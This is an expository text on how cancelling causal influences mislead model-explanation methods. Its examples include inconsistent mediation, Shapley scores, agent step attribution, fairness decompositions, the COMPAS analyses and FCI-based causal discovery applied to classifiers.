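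For the patient at (1, 1), the scores in the four-row table and the asymmetric scores range from −1 to 0 for age and from 1 to 2 for blood pressure. So whichever of these accounts is true, blood pressure raised this patient's predicted severity and mattered more than age. Whether age mattered at all depends on the graph and on how the method treats the mediator.

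## Opposing influences that cancel

Asymmetric Shapley values give age a score of zero for every patient in the running example. But if blood pressure causes the disease, age affects the disease in two ways that cancel. If only one of these effects changes, they will no longer cancel.

Influences can cancel when causal paths have opposite effects, when parts of a recorded difference between groups offset each other, when interaction offsets redundancy, or when individual cases offset each other in an average. A check that detects one kind of cancellation often misses the others.

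### Paths with opposite signs

A common textbook example concerns errors on an assembly line. More intelligent workers are better at detecting errors, so they make fewer, but they also get bored more easily, so they make more. Suppose, using invented figures, that one unit of intelligence raises error detection by 0.8 and boredom by 0.5, and that a unit of detection changes the number of errors by −0.5 and a unit of boredom by +0.8. Then the effects of intelligence are:

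- Through error detection: 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4
- Through boredom: 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.4

A regression of errors on intelligence alone gives a coefficient of 0. Adding boredom changes it to −0.4, and adding error detection instead changes it to +0.4. So intelligence looks irrelevant, helpful or harmful depending on which mediator, if any, the analyst recorded.

Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation. One of the paths can also be direct, as for age in the running example (−1 directly and +1 through blood pressure).

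Researchers traditionally looked for mediators only after finding a total effect to explain. *Number of children and maternal mental health* looked for them even though the number of children had no significant association with mental health among employed mothers in China. It found an indirect effect of 0.045 on anxiety through family conflict, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 0.072, and treats this as a case where an effect may be hidden by an opposing one. However, a total effect that isn't significant need not be zero. Even if nothing opposes it, an effect of 0.045 could be too small to detect among everything else that affects anxiety.

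The proportion mediated, a popular summary that divides the indirect effect by the total effect, also breaks down under inconsistent mediation. If both paths contribute +1, the proportion is 1/2, a sensible share. In the running example the total is zero, so the proportion is undefined. If the direct effect were −0.9, the total would be 0.1 and the proportion 1,000%, and at −1.1 the proportion would be −1,000%. A direct effect of −3 gives −50%, and a reader who ignores the sign would conclude that half of the effect runs through blood pressure, when that path works against the total.

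### A decisive step with no total effect

The same problem affects attempts to explain AI agents, which reach a decision through a series of model calls, searches and tool uses. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructs a chain of four steps:

1. A coin toss that nothing later uses.
2. A retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. Another coin toss that nothing uses.
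4. A tool call that copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is ½ × retrieval + ½ × tool call. To find the retrieval's total effect on a particular run, Mahale redraws the retrieval result at random and lets the tool call respond, keeping the random noise from the actual run. To find the direct effect, Mahale again redraws the retrieval result but holds the tool call at its actual value.

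In an ordinary run where the retrieval and the tool call are both 1, the outcome is 1. If the retrieval is redrawn as 0, the tool call copies it and the outcome is 0. The average outcome over the two possible redraws is ½, so the total effect is ½ − 1 = −½.

In a run where the retrieval is 1 and the tool call takes the opposite value, the outcome is ½·1 + ½·0 = ½. If the retrieval is redrawn as 0, the tool call becomes 1 and the outcome is still ½, so the retrieval's total effect is zero. With the tool call held at 0, however, the outcome would be 0 or ½, which averages ¼, so the direct effect is ¼ − ½ = −¼.

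| Step | Total effect, ordinary run | Direct effect, ordinary run | Total effect, opposite run | Direct effect, opposite run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

In 20,000 simulated runs, the tool call did the opposite 9.7% of the time. So on about one run in ten, the total effect of the retrieval is indistinguishable from that of an unused coin toss. Repeating the calculation would not help, because the zero effect is not a sampling error.

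Using fresh random noise for the later steps makes the problem worse. Rerunning the chain from the first coin toss then also redraws the retrieval, and Mahale proves that the unused toss gets the same total effect as the retrieval on every run.

The cancellation is exact only because the two weights are equal. When Mahale tried five other weights, no run gave an exact zero. But a total effect close to zero can be almost as misleading. With weights of 0.45 for the retrieval and 0.55 for the tool call, the retrieval's total effect on the opposite run is +0.05 and its direct effect is −0.225. Mahale had no live system to test, so it is unknown how often real agents behave like this. One plausible case is a retrieval that supports approving a loan but also prompts a later checking step to raise a flag.

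Mahale had planned to rank steps by the share of their effect that runs through later steps, ignoring signs. When the direct effect opposes the total, this share is

|indirect| / |total| = 1 + |direct| / |total|,

which is always greater than 1. A step that acts only through later steps scores exactly 1, so a step with two opposing effects outranks it. For example, let the outcome be 0.2 × retrieval − 0.8 × tool call. On an ordinary run with both at 1, the retrieval has a total effect of +0.3, a direct effect of −0.1 and therefore an indirect effect of +0.4. Its share is 4/3.

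Mahale noticed the flaw before collecting any data and amended the plan. The share is now undefined unless the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger in magnitude. The number of excluded steps has to appear next to the ranking. Capping the share at 1 would have been simpler but would have made steps with opposing effects look like pure mediators.

### Equal outcomes for two groups

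An observed difference between two groups includes confounding as well as causal effects, so more influences can cancel each other. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives the example of a company accused of religious discrimination in hiring. In the example, education makes people less religious and improves their chances of getting a job, so it is a confounder. Religion influences where people live, so location is a possible mediator.

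They divide the difference between the groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect and a "spurious" effect, which comes from confounders. In a linear system the three add up:

recorded difference = direct + indirect + spurious

Suppose a company gives each applicant a score. On average, compared with believers, non-believers lose 4 points directly and 2 points because they live further from the office, but gain 6 points because they are better educated. The difference between the groups' average scores is −4 − 2 + 6 = 0. Comparing these averages would reveal nothing wrong, although non-believers score on average 6 points less than believers with the same education.

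Their general result, the causal explanation formula, also covers nonlinear systems. It can be read as a route from one group's hiring rate to the other's:

1. Start with the hiring rate of believers. Change their religion but leave their location as it is.
2. Let their location change to what it would have been with the new religion.
3. Replace them with the actual non-believers, who also differ in education.

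The three changes in the hiring rate add up to the recorded difference. Zhang and Bareinboim measure the last two changes in the reverse direction, so their formula subtracts them:

recorded difference = direct − reverse indirect − reverse spurious

The minus signs help to explain how two negative effects could cancel in a simulation in the paper. The direct effect was −0.81 and the indirect effect −0.80, but the recorded difference was only 0.009.

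Nearly the same numbers would arise if all believers lived near a place of worship, all non-believers lived further away, and the company hired 90% of applicants who fit this pattern and 10% of those who don't. Both groups would then have a hiring rate of 90%. Changing only an applicant's religion would lower the rate to 10%, as would changing only their location, so each effect is −0.8. Changing both would bring the rate back to 90%, because the effect of religion depends on location.

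Nobody could learn this rule from the records, because everyone in them fits the pattern. Zhang and Bareinboim allowed for hidden confounders in their simulation and estimated the effects using a special randomised procedure. Ordinary records are enough to estimate the effects when there are no hidden confounders and the records contain every relevant combination of features.

The opposite error is also possible. In another of their simulations, the company hired on education alone. The two groups' hiring rates differed as much as possible, while the total, direct and indirect effects of religion were all close to zero. The spurious effect accounted for the entire difference.

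### Interaction against redundancy

Importance scores can hide cancellation even when the question isn't causal. In the earlier XOR model, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, neither feature alone helps predict the output, but together they determine it. This interaction makes the features more informative together than separately. Redundancy has the opposite effect, since a copy of a known feature adds no information.

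König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show that the two can offset each other exactly. They define the predictive power v(S) of a set of features as the variance of the best prediction from those features, and the cooperative impact of two features as

v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2).

For XOR this is 0.25 − 0 − 0 = 0.25. Their example of cancellation is

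Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2,

where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5. The variance of Y is 2 + 2·0.5 + 6·1.25 = 10.5, and the two features together explain all of it. For somebody who knows only X1, the expected value of X2 is 0.5·X1, so the best prediction is 1.5·X1 + (√6/2)·X1². Its variance is 2.25 + 3 = 5.25, exactly half of the total. The same holds for X2, so the cooperative impact is zero.

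For the simpler target Y = X1 + X2 with independent features, each feature alone also explains half of the variance, and both together explain all of it. Any method that uses only these proportions must give the two cases the same scores. Such methods include splitting the explained variance with Shapley's formula and the common practice of retraining the model without a feature to see how much accuracy it loses.

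König and colleagues separate the two forces by fitting the best additive model, g1(X1) + g2(X2), alongside the full model. The pure interaction, h, is the part of the full model that the additive model cannot reproduce. In the example, g1 is X1 + 0.98·X1² plus a constant, and g2 has the same form. The squares appear because the product of two correlated features tends to be large when either feature is far from zero, so an additive model can partly reproduce the product.

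The cooperative impact is then the variance of h minus a dependence term with two parts:

- Cross-predictability, which is how much of the variance of g1 could be predicted from X2, plus how much of the variance of g2 could be predicted from X1. Here it is 0.74.
- Twice the covariance of g1 and g2, which here is 1.96.

The variance of h is 2.7, so the cooperative impact is 2.7 − 0.74 − 1.96 = 0. Cross-predictability always lowers the cooperative impact, but a negative covariance raises it.

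In another of their examples, students get 4 points in an exam for doing their homework and 2 points for attending a review session. Half of the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of those who attend have done the homework, compared with three-quarters of those who don't attend. The average score is therefore 4·¼ + 2 = 3 points for those who attend and 4·¾ = 3 points for the rest. Attendance alone doesn't help predict a student's score, even though attending adds 2 points for every student.

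The table applies the decomposition to all four examples. In each row, the first four numbers add up to the last.

| Target | X1 alone | X2 alone | Interaction | Dependence | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| X1 + X2, independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2, covariance 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 | +2.7 | −2.7 | 10.5 |
| 4 × homework + 2 × review session | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 3 |

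Similar patterns occur in real data. König and colleagues analysed about 6,500 wines with quality ratings and ten chemical measurements. Retraining without residual sugar lowered accuracy more than retraining without most other features, but sugar predicted little by itself. Sweeter wines are denser, and in the model sugar and density have opposing effects on quality, so these effects largely cancel unless the model has both features. Citric acidity, by contrast, was among the best single predictors, but retraining without it barely lowered accuracy because other features carried the same information.

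The decomposition concerns prediction, so it can't show whether density itself affects the rating or is a proxy for something else. It also needs accurate estimates of both the full model and the additive one, because it computes the interaction from the difference between them.

### Opposite effects in different cases

A feature's average effect can be zero because the feature has opposite effects on different records. Suppose each extra unit of age raises a model's output by 2 for women and lowers it by 2 for men, and half the records belong to each sex. A partial dependence plot for age, which averages the output over all the records, is then flat.

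Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting a separate curve for each record, called an individual conditional expectation curve. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out that the partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the example, half of the individual curves have a slope of +2 and half have a slope of −2. For XOR, the average stays at ½ while every individual curve runs from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

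However, individual curves don't reveal opposing paths. In the running example, every patient's curve for age has a slope of −1, because drawing it means holding blood pressure fixed. The plot shows the direct effect but not the offsetting effect through blood pressure. A plot of the total effect would be flat for every patient, so splitting the patients into groups would not help. Individual curves also have the same weakness as the marginal rule, since they use combinations of features that may never occur.

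Averages can also hide opposing effects in experiments on language models. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes tests of steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as the steering got stronger, but steering moved the answer the wrong way on a significant fraction of the questions.

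The note recommends reporting both the mean and the variance of an effect. That would reveal the variation but not its cause, and a researcher who keeps dividing the data until the effects look uniform will eventually find a pattern that is due to chance.

### Is cancellation too rare to matter?

One can accept all of these examples and still object that they depend on carefully chosen numbers. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, examine this objection for linear systems. In their simplest case, X1 affects X3 directly with strength a, and through X2 with strengths b and c. X1 and X3 are uncorrelated only if

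a + b·c = 0.

If the three strengths come from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls this argument perhaps the most powerful and frequently used defence of faithfulness.

The defence concerns exact zeros, but analysts work with finite data, where a small correlation looks the same as none. If the direct effect of age in the running example were −0.9, its total effect would be 0.1 and its correlation with the disease about 0.06. An analyst would need roughly 1,200 records for that correlation to lie two standard errors from zero. A study of 500 patients would usually find no significant link between age and the disease, even though age's direct effect would be nine times as large as its total effect.

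Such near-cancellations aren't particularly rare. If a, b and c are each equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, as Uhler and colleagues assume, then about one system in twenty has a direct effect larger than 0.2 and a total effect smaller than 0.1, ignoring signs.

The risk grows with the number of variables and routes. Uhler and colleagues calculated how often a system contains at least one real relation weaker than a given threshold. With ten variables and a threshold of 0.01, this happens in at least 9% of systems if only one route connects any two variables. Those relations are weak because their links are weak, since there is no second route to cancel the first. If the ten variables form a single loop, so that two routes connect each pair, it happens in at least 37% of systems. Detecting a relation of strength 0.01 takes about 40,000 records.

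These figures include relations that hold only when other variables are fixed, so they overstate the danger for an analyst interested in one total effect. They matter more for causal discovery, which may test many such relations. The figures also depend on the assumed range of strengths, and the real distribution of strengths is unknown.

### Cancellation by design

The argument from coincidence also assumes that nothing adjusts the strengths of the opposing influences to each other, but a thermostat adjusts the heating to offset the cold. *Milton Friedman's Thermostat Analogy* (2019) recounts Friedman's example of a house with a good thermostat. Fuel use rises when it gets colder outside, but the indoor temperature stays constant, so it isn't correlated with either fuel use or the weather. Someone who concluded that heating doesn't warm the house might turn off the furnace to save money.

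*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) writes this as a linear system with opposing paths. Each morning the owner measures the outdoor temperature X and sets the cooling C, which is negative when the house needs heating. To keep the indoor temperature Y at a target y0, the owner uses

C = X − y0 + noise1 and Y = X − C + noise2.

An extra degree outside warms the house by one degree directly and cools it by one degree through C. These effects cancel, leaving Y = y0 − noise1 + noise2, which doesn't contain X. A regression of Y on both X and C still recovers the correct effects, +1 and −1, because the owner's adjustments are slightly imprecise. With perfect adjustments, C would be an exact function of X and no regression could separate their effects.

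The post adds that if the owner responded to each degree with only 0.999 degrees of cooling, the cancellation would no longer be exact and the usual methods would work. They would work in principle, but would need too much data to be practical. If the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the indoor temperature one of 1 degree, the remaining correlation is 0.01, which would take about 40,000 mornings, or 110 years, to detect.

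Most real thermostats measure the room and not the weather. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a controller of this type:

rate of change of heating = k × (target − room temperature)

room temperature = heating + disturbance

The disturbance stands for the weather and everything else that affects the room. With k = 100 and a disturbance that changed over about a second, the correlation between heating and room temperature was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. Heating and the disturbance are connected only through the room temperature, but their correlation was −0.999.

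The first correlation is close to zero because, with the target at zero, the room temperature is proportional to the heating's rate of change. A quantity that ends where it began has no correlation with its own rate of change over that period. Neither a different value of k nor a longer record would reveal the link. Kennaway argues that such systems are common in biology and the social sciences, where living things and institutions keep many quantities stable.

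Including both causes in a regression is less reliable here than in the owner's morning routine. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the analyst can measure only 90% of the variance of the disturbance. The published correlations imply that a regression of room temperature on heating and the measured disturbance would give each a coefficient of about 0.02, when the true value is 1. This happens because the controller also responds to the unmeasured part of the disturbance, so heating is negatively correlated with that part.

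An experiment can also mislead someone who doesn't know about the controller. For example, putting a candle next to the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat reduces the heating. Kennaway advises looking for a variable that stays constant when it should change. If the room's temperature barely changes when a disturbance should clearly affect it, something is probably opposing the disturbance, and whatever changes at the same time is a candidate.

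Training can adjust a model in a similar way. Suppose that age has nothing to do with the disease but raises blood pressure by some amount k per unit:

X2 = k·X1 + 0.5·Y

The perfect model is then f = 2·X2 − 2k·X1. Age raises the output by 2k through blood pressure and lowers it by 2k directly. If age had a larger effect on blood pressure, training would give age a correspondingly larger negative weight, and the two influences would still cancel. The coefficient of −1 in the running example is therefore a result of training, not a coincidence.

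When a linear model is fitted by least squares, its errors on the training data are uncorrelated with every feature, so its output has the same covariance with each feature as the target does. If the target is uncorrelated with age, the output will be too, however heavily the model relies on age. Any suppressor that is uncorrelated with the target therefore produces this kind of cancellation. On new data the cancellation is only approximate, and it fails if the relation between age and blood pressure changes.

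Faithfulness is a much safer assumption about the causes of a disease than about a model that predicts it. Nobody adjusts the effects of age on a disease so that they sum to zero, although evolution may have done something similar for quantities the body regulates. But training routinely adjusts a model's weights to one another, and some neural networks compensate when a researcher disables one of their components.

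People also sometimes create cancellation deliberately. Zhang and Bareinboim consider policies that give a disadvantaged group a direct advantage to offset a gap caused by other factors. If education and location leave the group 10 points behind, a bonus of up to 10 points narrows or closes the gap, and Zhang and Bareinboim call such a policy "narrowly tailored". A larger bonus puts the other group at a disadvantage. At exactly 10 points the recorded difference is zero, and an auditor cannot tell from the group averages alone whether the employer ignores group membership or uses it to offset the other factors.

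## Finding the causes of a model's output from recorded data alone

Courts in the United States use a commercial product called COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The formula is secret, so outsiders can only collect the scores and facts about the defendants, then try to work out what determines the scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this for Broward County, Florida, after obtaining the scores through a public records request.

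### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts whether a defendant received a medium or high score rather than a low one. The features are race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, and ProPublica reported that they were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

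The published coefficients imply that this percentage applies to one type of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. His chance of a higher score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, so a black defendant is only 26% more likely than a white one to get a higher score. In its news story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from the other factors.

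Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, repeated the regression and also found a large coefficient for race, but they deny that it shows what COMPAS uses. One reason is that ProPublica sorted defendants into only three age groups. They estimated the real effect of age from the lowest score at each age, assuming that people with these scores have no other risk factors. In the score for violent crime, their estimate falls by 0.205 per year up to the age of about 22, then by 0.070 per year until the mid-thirties, and more slowly after that. A 19-year-old would therefore score 0.71 higher than a 24-year-old with the same record, but the regression puts both in the group under 25. If the black defendants in that group are younger on average than the white ones, the coefficient for race includes part of the effect of age.

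In the first version of the paper, posted under the same title, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) mistakenly stated that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The objection still holds after the correction, because the three broad age groups ProPublica used also fit the estimated curve badly.

Missing features are a more serious problem. According to the company's documentation, the scores also draw on a questionnaire, including 12 items on work and education and 10 on substance abuse. ProPublica had none of these answers. If the answers differ by race, the regression's coefficient for race will include some of their effect. The documented formula for the violent-crime score has no term for race, so a coefficient for race may reflect only the missing items.

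Rudin and colleagues also tried to predict what remained of the scores after they subtracted the age effect. Adding race to the other features barely improved the predictions. For the general score, it reduced a random forest's typical error from 0.533 to 0.524. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) conclude more generally that a model built to imitate another may rely on different features, because features are often correlated.

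These arguments refute ProPublica's inference more convincingly than they support the opposite conclusion. The estimate of the age effect assumes that, at most ages, someone in the data has the lowest possible risk on every questionnaire scale, and the researchers had no data on two of the scales. A small gain in accuracy from adding race also proves little when features overlap, since criminal record may already reflect race. ProPublica's other main finding does not depend on the regression, because it concerns the scores' errors rather than the formula behind them. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score.

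The company, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), replied that the formula in its guide for practitioners was only an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as evidence for their guess that the real formula transforms age. The number of inputs is also disputed. Critics often cite 137, the number of items the company collects, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* denies that the risk score uses that many. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 for the violent-crime score.

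### Searching for a causal graph

The regression failed because it assumed the wrong shape for one effect and lacked some of the relevant features. Causal discovery algorithms test which variables are independent of each other and keep only the causal graphs that fit the results. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) applies one of these algorithms, FCI (Fast Causal Inference), to the predictions of image classifiers. FCI allows for hidden common causes, so it does not require a complete list of features.

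The classifiers take pixels as input, but a single pixel explains little. Sani and colleagues therefore use features that people have annotated, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and add the classifier's prediction as one more variable. They impose one rule in advance, that the prediction cannot cause any of the features, because a classifier's output does not change the picture. FCI then proceeds as follows:

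1. Connect every pair of variables with an edge.
2. For each pair, test whether the two variables are independent. If they are not, test again with one other variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. As soon as a test finds independence, delete the edge and note which variables were fixed.
3. Find every trio A – B – C in which A and C have no edge between them. If B was not among the variables held fixed when A and C became independent, B is a collider, so draw arrowheads into B from both sides.
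4. Test the remaining edges again with additional sets of variables, because hidden causes can make the first round miss some independences. Then redo step 3.
5. Fill in the other ends of the edges wherever only one choice avoids creating a new collider or a loop.

Step 3 works because fixing the middle variable removes an association in a chain or a fork but creates one at a collider. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, and a circle means that the data leave this open. For a feature Z and the prediction, the possible results are:

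| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → prediction | Z is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ prediction | A hidden variable causes both, and Z is not a cause |
| Z o→ prediction | Z is a cause, or a hidden variable causes both, or both are true |
| No edge | Z is independent of the prediction, at least once certain other features are fixed |

Records alone can sometimes establish that a feature Z causes the prediction. Suppose FCI has already found an arrowhead from A into Z, and that A becomes independent of the prediction after conditioning on Z. If only a hidden variable linked Z to the prediction, Z would be a collider between A and that variable, and conditioning on Z would create an association between A and the prediction. Since no association appears, Z must be a cause of the prediction.

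### A simulation with a missing feature

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 artificial images containing bars, circles and rectangles. Each image came with a simulated person's yes-or-no response, which depended only on vertical bars and circles. By their formula, the chance of a yes was 38% with neither shape, 88% with a vertical bar alone, 78% with a circle alone and 98% with both. Rectangles did not affect the response, but they were more common in images with a circle or a horizontal bar. Horizontal and vertical bars tended not to occur together.

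They trained a neural network to predict the response from the pixels, and it was right for 81% of 2,000 further images. They then ran FCI on the network's predictions but left the circle out of the list of features, as might happen when annotators overlook an important feature. FCI gave correct results for three features: it marked the vertical bar as a possible cause (o→), drew a two-headed edge (↔) between the rectangle and the prediction, and found no edge for the horizontal bar.

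The tests that lead to the two-headed edge between the rectangle and the prediction can be reconstructed from the formulas. Horizontal bars are associated with the prediction only because vertical bars are rarer when horizontal bars are present. Fixing the vertical bar removes this association, so FCI deletes the edge between the horizontal bar and the prediction. The rectangle was not fixed in that test, so it must be a collider between the two. The arrowhead at the rectangle means that it does not cause the prediction, and the rule imposed in advance means that the prediction does not cause the rectangle. The rectangle and the prediction must therefore share a hidden cause, which is the withheld circle.

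A method that assumes no hidden common causes would get this wrong. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) uses PC, a simpler relative of FCI that makes this assumption, to find the direct causes of a model's output. It then compares the predictions for records that differ in only one of these causes. Because the output causes nothing else in the table, every variable still connected to it after the search must be a direct cause, and the search can handle thousands of features. In the simulation, the rectangle would stay connected to the prediction, so the method would wrongly list it as a cause.

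### Birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues next tested photographs of birds, grouping the species into nine classes, such as sparrows, and keeping 3,538 images. They merged the 312 yes-or-no annotations into 26 attributes. The classifier labelled about 87% of the test images correctly. They drew 50 random resamples of the data, ran FCI on each, and counted how often each attribute came out as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape and wing pattern did so most consistently, followed by tail shape.

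LIME and SHAP, applied to the same classifier for comparison, highlighted regions of the image, often most of the bird. Wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same region, so you can't tell from a highlighted wing which of them matters.

The other classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The data were 120 images of patients with pneumonia and 119 of controls, with seven findings extracted from the radiologists' reports. The classifier's accuracy was about 75%. Over 100 resamples, FCI most consistently selected atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lung). Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

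The design of the X-ray test weakens that reassurance. The controls came from reports with no findings, so none of them had any of the seven features. Every finding in the data therefore belongs to a pneumonia patient and will be associated with the output of any classifier that can tell the two groups apart. This is true even if the classifier relies on something unrelated, such as the type of scanner. The count of "possible causes" includes o→ edges, which allow for this kind of hidden common cause.

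Nobody knows the true causes of either classifier's output. Sani and colleagues acknowledge this, call their assessment subjective, and say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. Resampling shows whether a result is stable, but a wrong result can also be stable if the method makes the same mistake every time. The simulation is therefore the only test of accuracy, and it covers one small graph with one hidden cause.

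### How cancellation misleads the search

FCI relies on faithfulness because it treats every independence as a missing causal link. The running example, f = 2·X2 − X1, violates this assumption because the influences of age (X1) on the output cancel. Given the ages, blood pressures (X2) and outputs, FCI would therefore wrongly conclude that there is no causal link between age and the output.

Age has zero correlation with the output, so FCI's first test deletes the edge between them. FCI then never tests the pair with blood pressure fixed, a test that would have revealed a perfect relation. Because age and the output have no edge and were found to be independent without fixing blood pressure, step 3 marks blood pressure as a collider, with an arrowhead pointing into it from the output's side. The output cannot cause blood pressure, so FCI draws a two-headed edge between blood pressure and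 the output.

FCI reports that neither feature causes the output, although the model uses only these two. The error about age is easy to foresee, but FCI also misclassifies blood pressure, which has the larger coefficient. It does so by the same reasoning that correctly ruled out the rectangle, because the two situations produce the same pattern of independences.

Li and colleagues' method would do somewhat better. It would keep blood pressure as the only direct cause, but with age left out, it would estimate the effect as 1.5 per unit instead of 2.

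An analyst who has all the model's inputs can catch the mistake, because hidden variables can then affect the output only through the recorded features. A two-headed edge between a feature and the output therefore shows that something went wrong. An ordinary regression of the output on both features would recover the coefficients −1 and 2 exactly. But FCI is meant for cases where some inputs are missing, and in those cases a two-headed edge is plausible.

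Such cancellations are common in trained models, because training sets the weights so that a suppressor's influences offset each other. They need not be exact to cause trouble. If the coefficient of age is −0.95, the output is

f = 2·X2 − 0.95·X1 = 2e + 0.05·X1,

where e is the part of blood pressure unrelated to age. The variance of f is 3 + 0.0025, so its correlation with age is 0.05/√3.0025, or about 0.03. A test at the usual 5% level needs some 9,400 records to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 3,538 records, the number of bird images, the chance is about 40%. With 239, the number of X-rays, it is about 7%.

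Resampling does not help, because resamples of a dataset that shows no correlation will mostly show none either. A more lenient test would keep more true edges, but also more false ones. At a 20% significance level, a single test would wrongly keep an edge between two unrelated variables one time in five.

### Features that determine one another

Faithfulness also fails when one feature is an exact function of another. Suppose a table records wingspan in both centimetres and inches, and the prediction depends on wingspan. Once the centimetres are fixed, the inches cannot vary, so they are independent of the prediction and FCI deletes the edge between the inches and the prediction. It deletes the edge between the centimetres and the prediction for the same reason, so wingspan seems not to affect the prediction. Sani and colleagues assume that no features are related in this way, and suggest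 that people may have to select the features beforehand.

Categories create the same problem less visibly. Analysts usually turn a category such as port of departure into several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is 1 for each record. Any one column can then be calculated from the others, so a standard independence test fails because it has to invert a matrix that has no inverse. In *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) run FCI twice, once without the first column of each category and once without the last, and merge the two graphs. The merged graph keeps any edge that appears in either one, although they call this rule majority voting.

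Salgado and colleagues tested the method on records of 891 Titanic passengers and found that sex, ticket class and age were central to survival. Their evidence is that SHAP and a decision tree rank the same features highest. But they had introduced causal discovery because SHAP captures only associations, so agreement with SHAP cannot show that the graph's edges are causal. The graph also contains the passengers' actual survival rather than a model's predictions, so it explains the data, not a model. They say they have not yet tested the method on artificial data with a known graph.

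### Testing the model directly

Inferring causes from recorded data seems unnecessary when an analyst can run the model. In the running example, the analyst can show that the model uses age by comparing two runs that differ only in age, without assuming faithfulness. Sani and colleagues accept that simulated interventions may be more informative than recorded data, and describe two cases where such interventions exposed a problem.

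In one case, researchers had pictures of the same skin lesions with and without violet markings. The markings significantly changed how likely a commercial classifier was to call a lesion cancerous. In the other, users found that a Google image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. When someone crudely recoloured the hand beige, the label changed to "monocular".

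Many people affected by a model cannot run it, so they cannot test it directly. Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables and the scoring process, but Rudin and colleagues point out that defendants do not. FCI needs only the predictions and a table of features. In a case like COMPAS, it would allow for the missing questionnaire items, but it might well return nothing more definite than an o→ edge, which leaves open whether the feature affects the prediction, the two share an unmeasured cause, or both.

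The other difficulty is that people cannot always set a feature at will. An analyst can change any pixel, but the shape of a wing depends on many pixels. An edit that changes the shape may also change the wing's pattern, the bird's outline or the image's texture, and the classifier may respond to any of these. The edit that recoloured the hand may likewise have altered more than skin colour. Sani and colleagues expected generative models to make realistic edits feasible, such as adding fluid to the lungs in an X-ray along with only the changes that the fluid would cause. Analysts could also use such edits to check the graphs that FCI produces.

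### When a direct test says something about the world

Running the model does not show whether the real outcome would respond in the same way as the model's output. A theorem by Cheng and colleagues links the two, but it requires, among other things, that no relevant variable is missing. They also examine what happens when some direct causes are hidden.

If a hidden cause has a recorded stand-in (a feature that causes it or results from it), changing that feature in the model still affects the output. But other features can also affect it. For example, suppose an unrecorded infection causes the disease, and both the infection and age raise blood pressure. Blood pressure is then a stand-in for the infection, and age is a suppressor.

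To remove such false causes, Cheng and colleagues propose dropping every feature that is independent of the outcome. This correctly removes age in the infection example. But in the version of the running example where age has opposing effects on the disease, the test drops age even though it is a real cause. Their theorem rules this out by assuming faithfulness, so for questions about causes in the world, the direct test depends on the same assumption as FCI.

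Hidden causes do more harm when no recorded variable stands in for them. Cheng and colleagues generated random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables and trained two kinds of model on 10,000 records from each. With nothing hidden, the agreement between the true direct causes and the features with non-zero effects was well over 90%. With two to six hidden causes of this kind, it fell to between 69% and 86%. The percentages appear to measure the share of true causes that the method found, which would leave out features it wrongly identified as causes. Randomly generated graphs are also unlikely to contain strong cancellations, so the experiment hardly tests the faithfulness assumption.

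A model can predict well without reflecting the causes of what it predicts. In simulated car insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six largest effects all belonged to direct causes of the cost. In the random forest, the severity of the accident had the fourth and fifth largest effects, although it influences the cost only through other variables.

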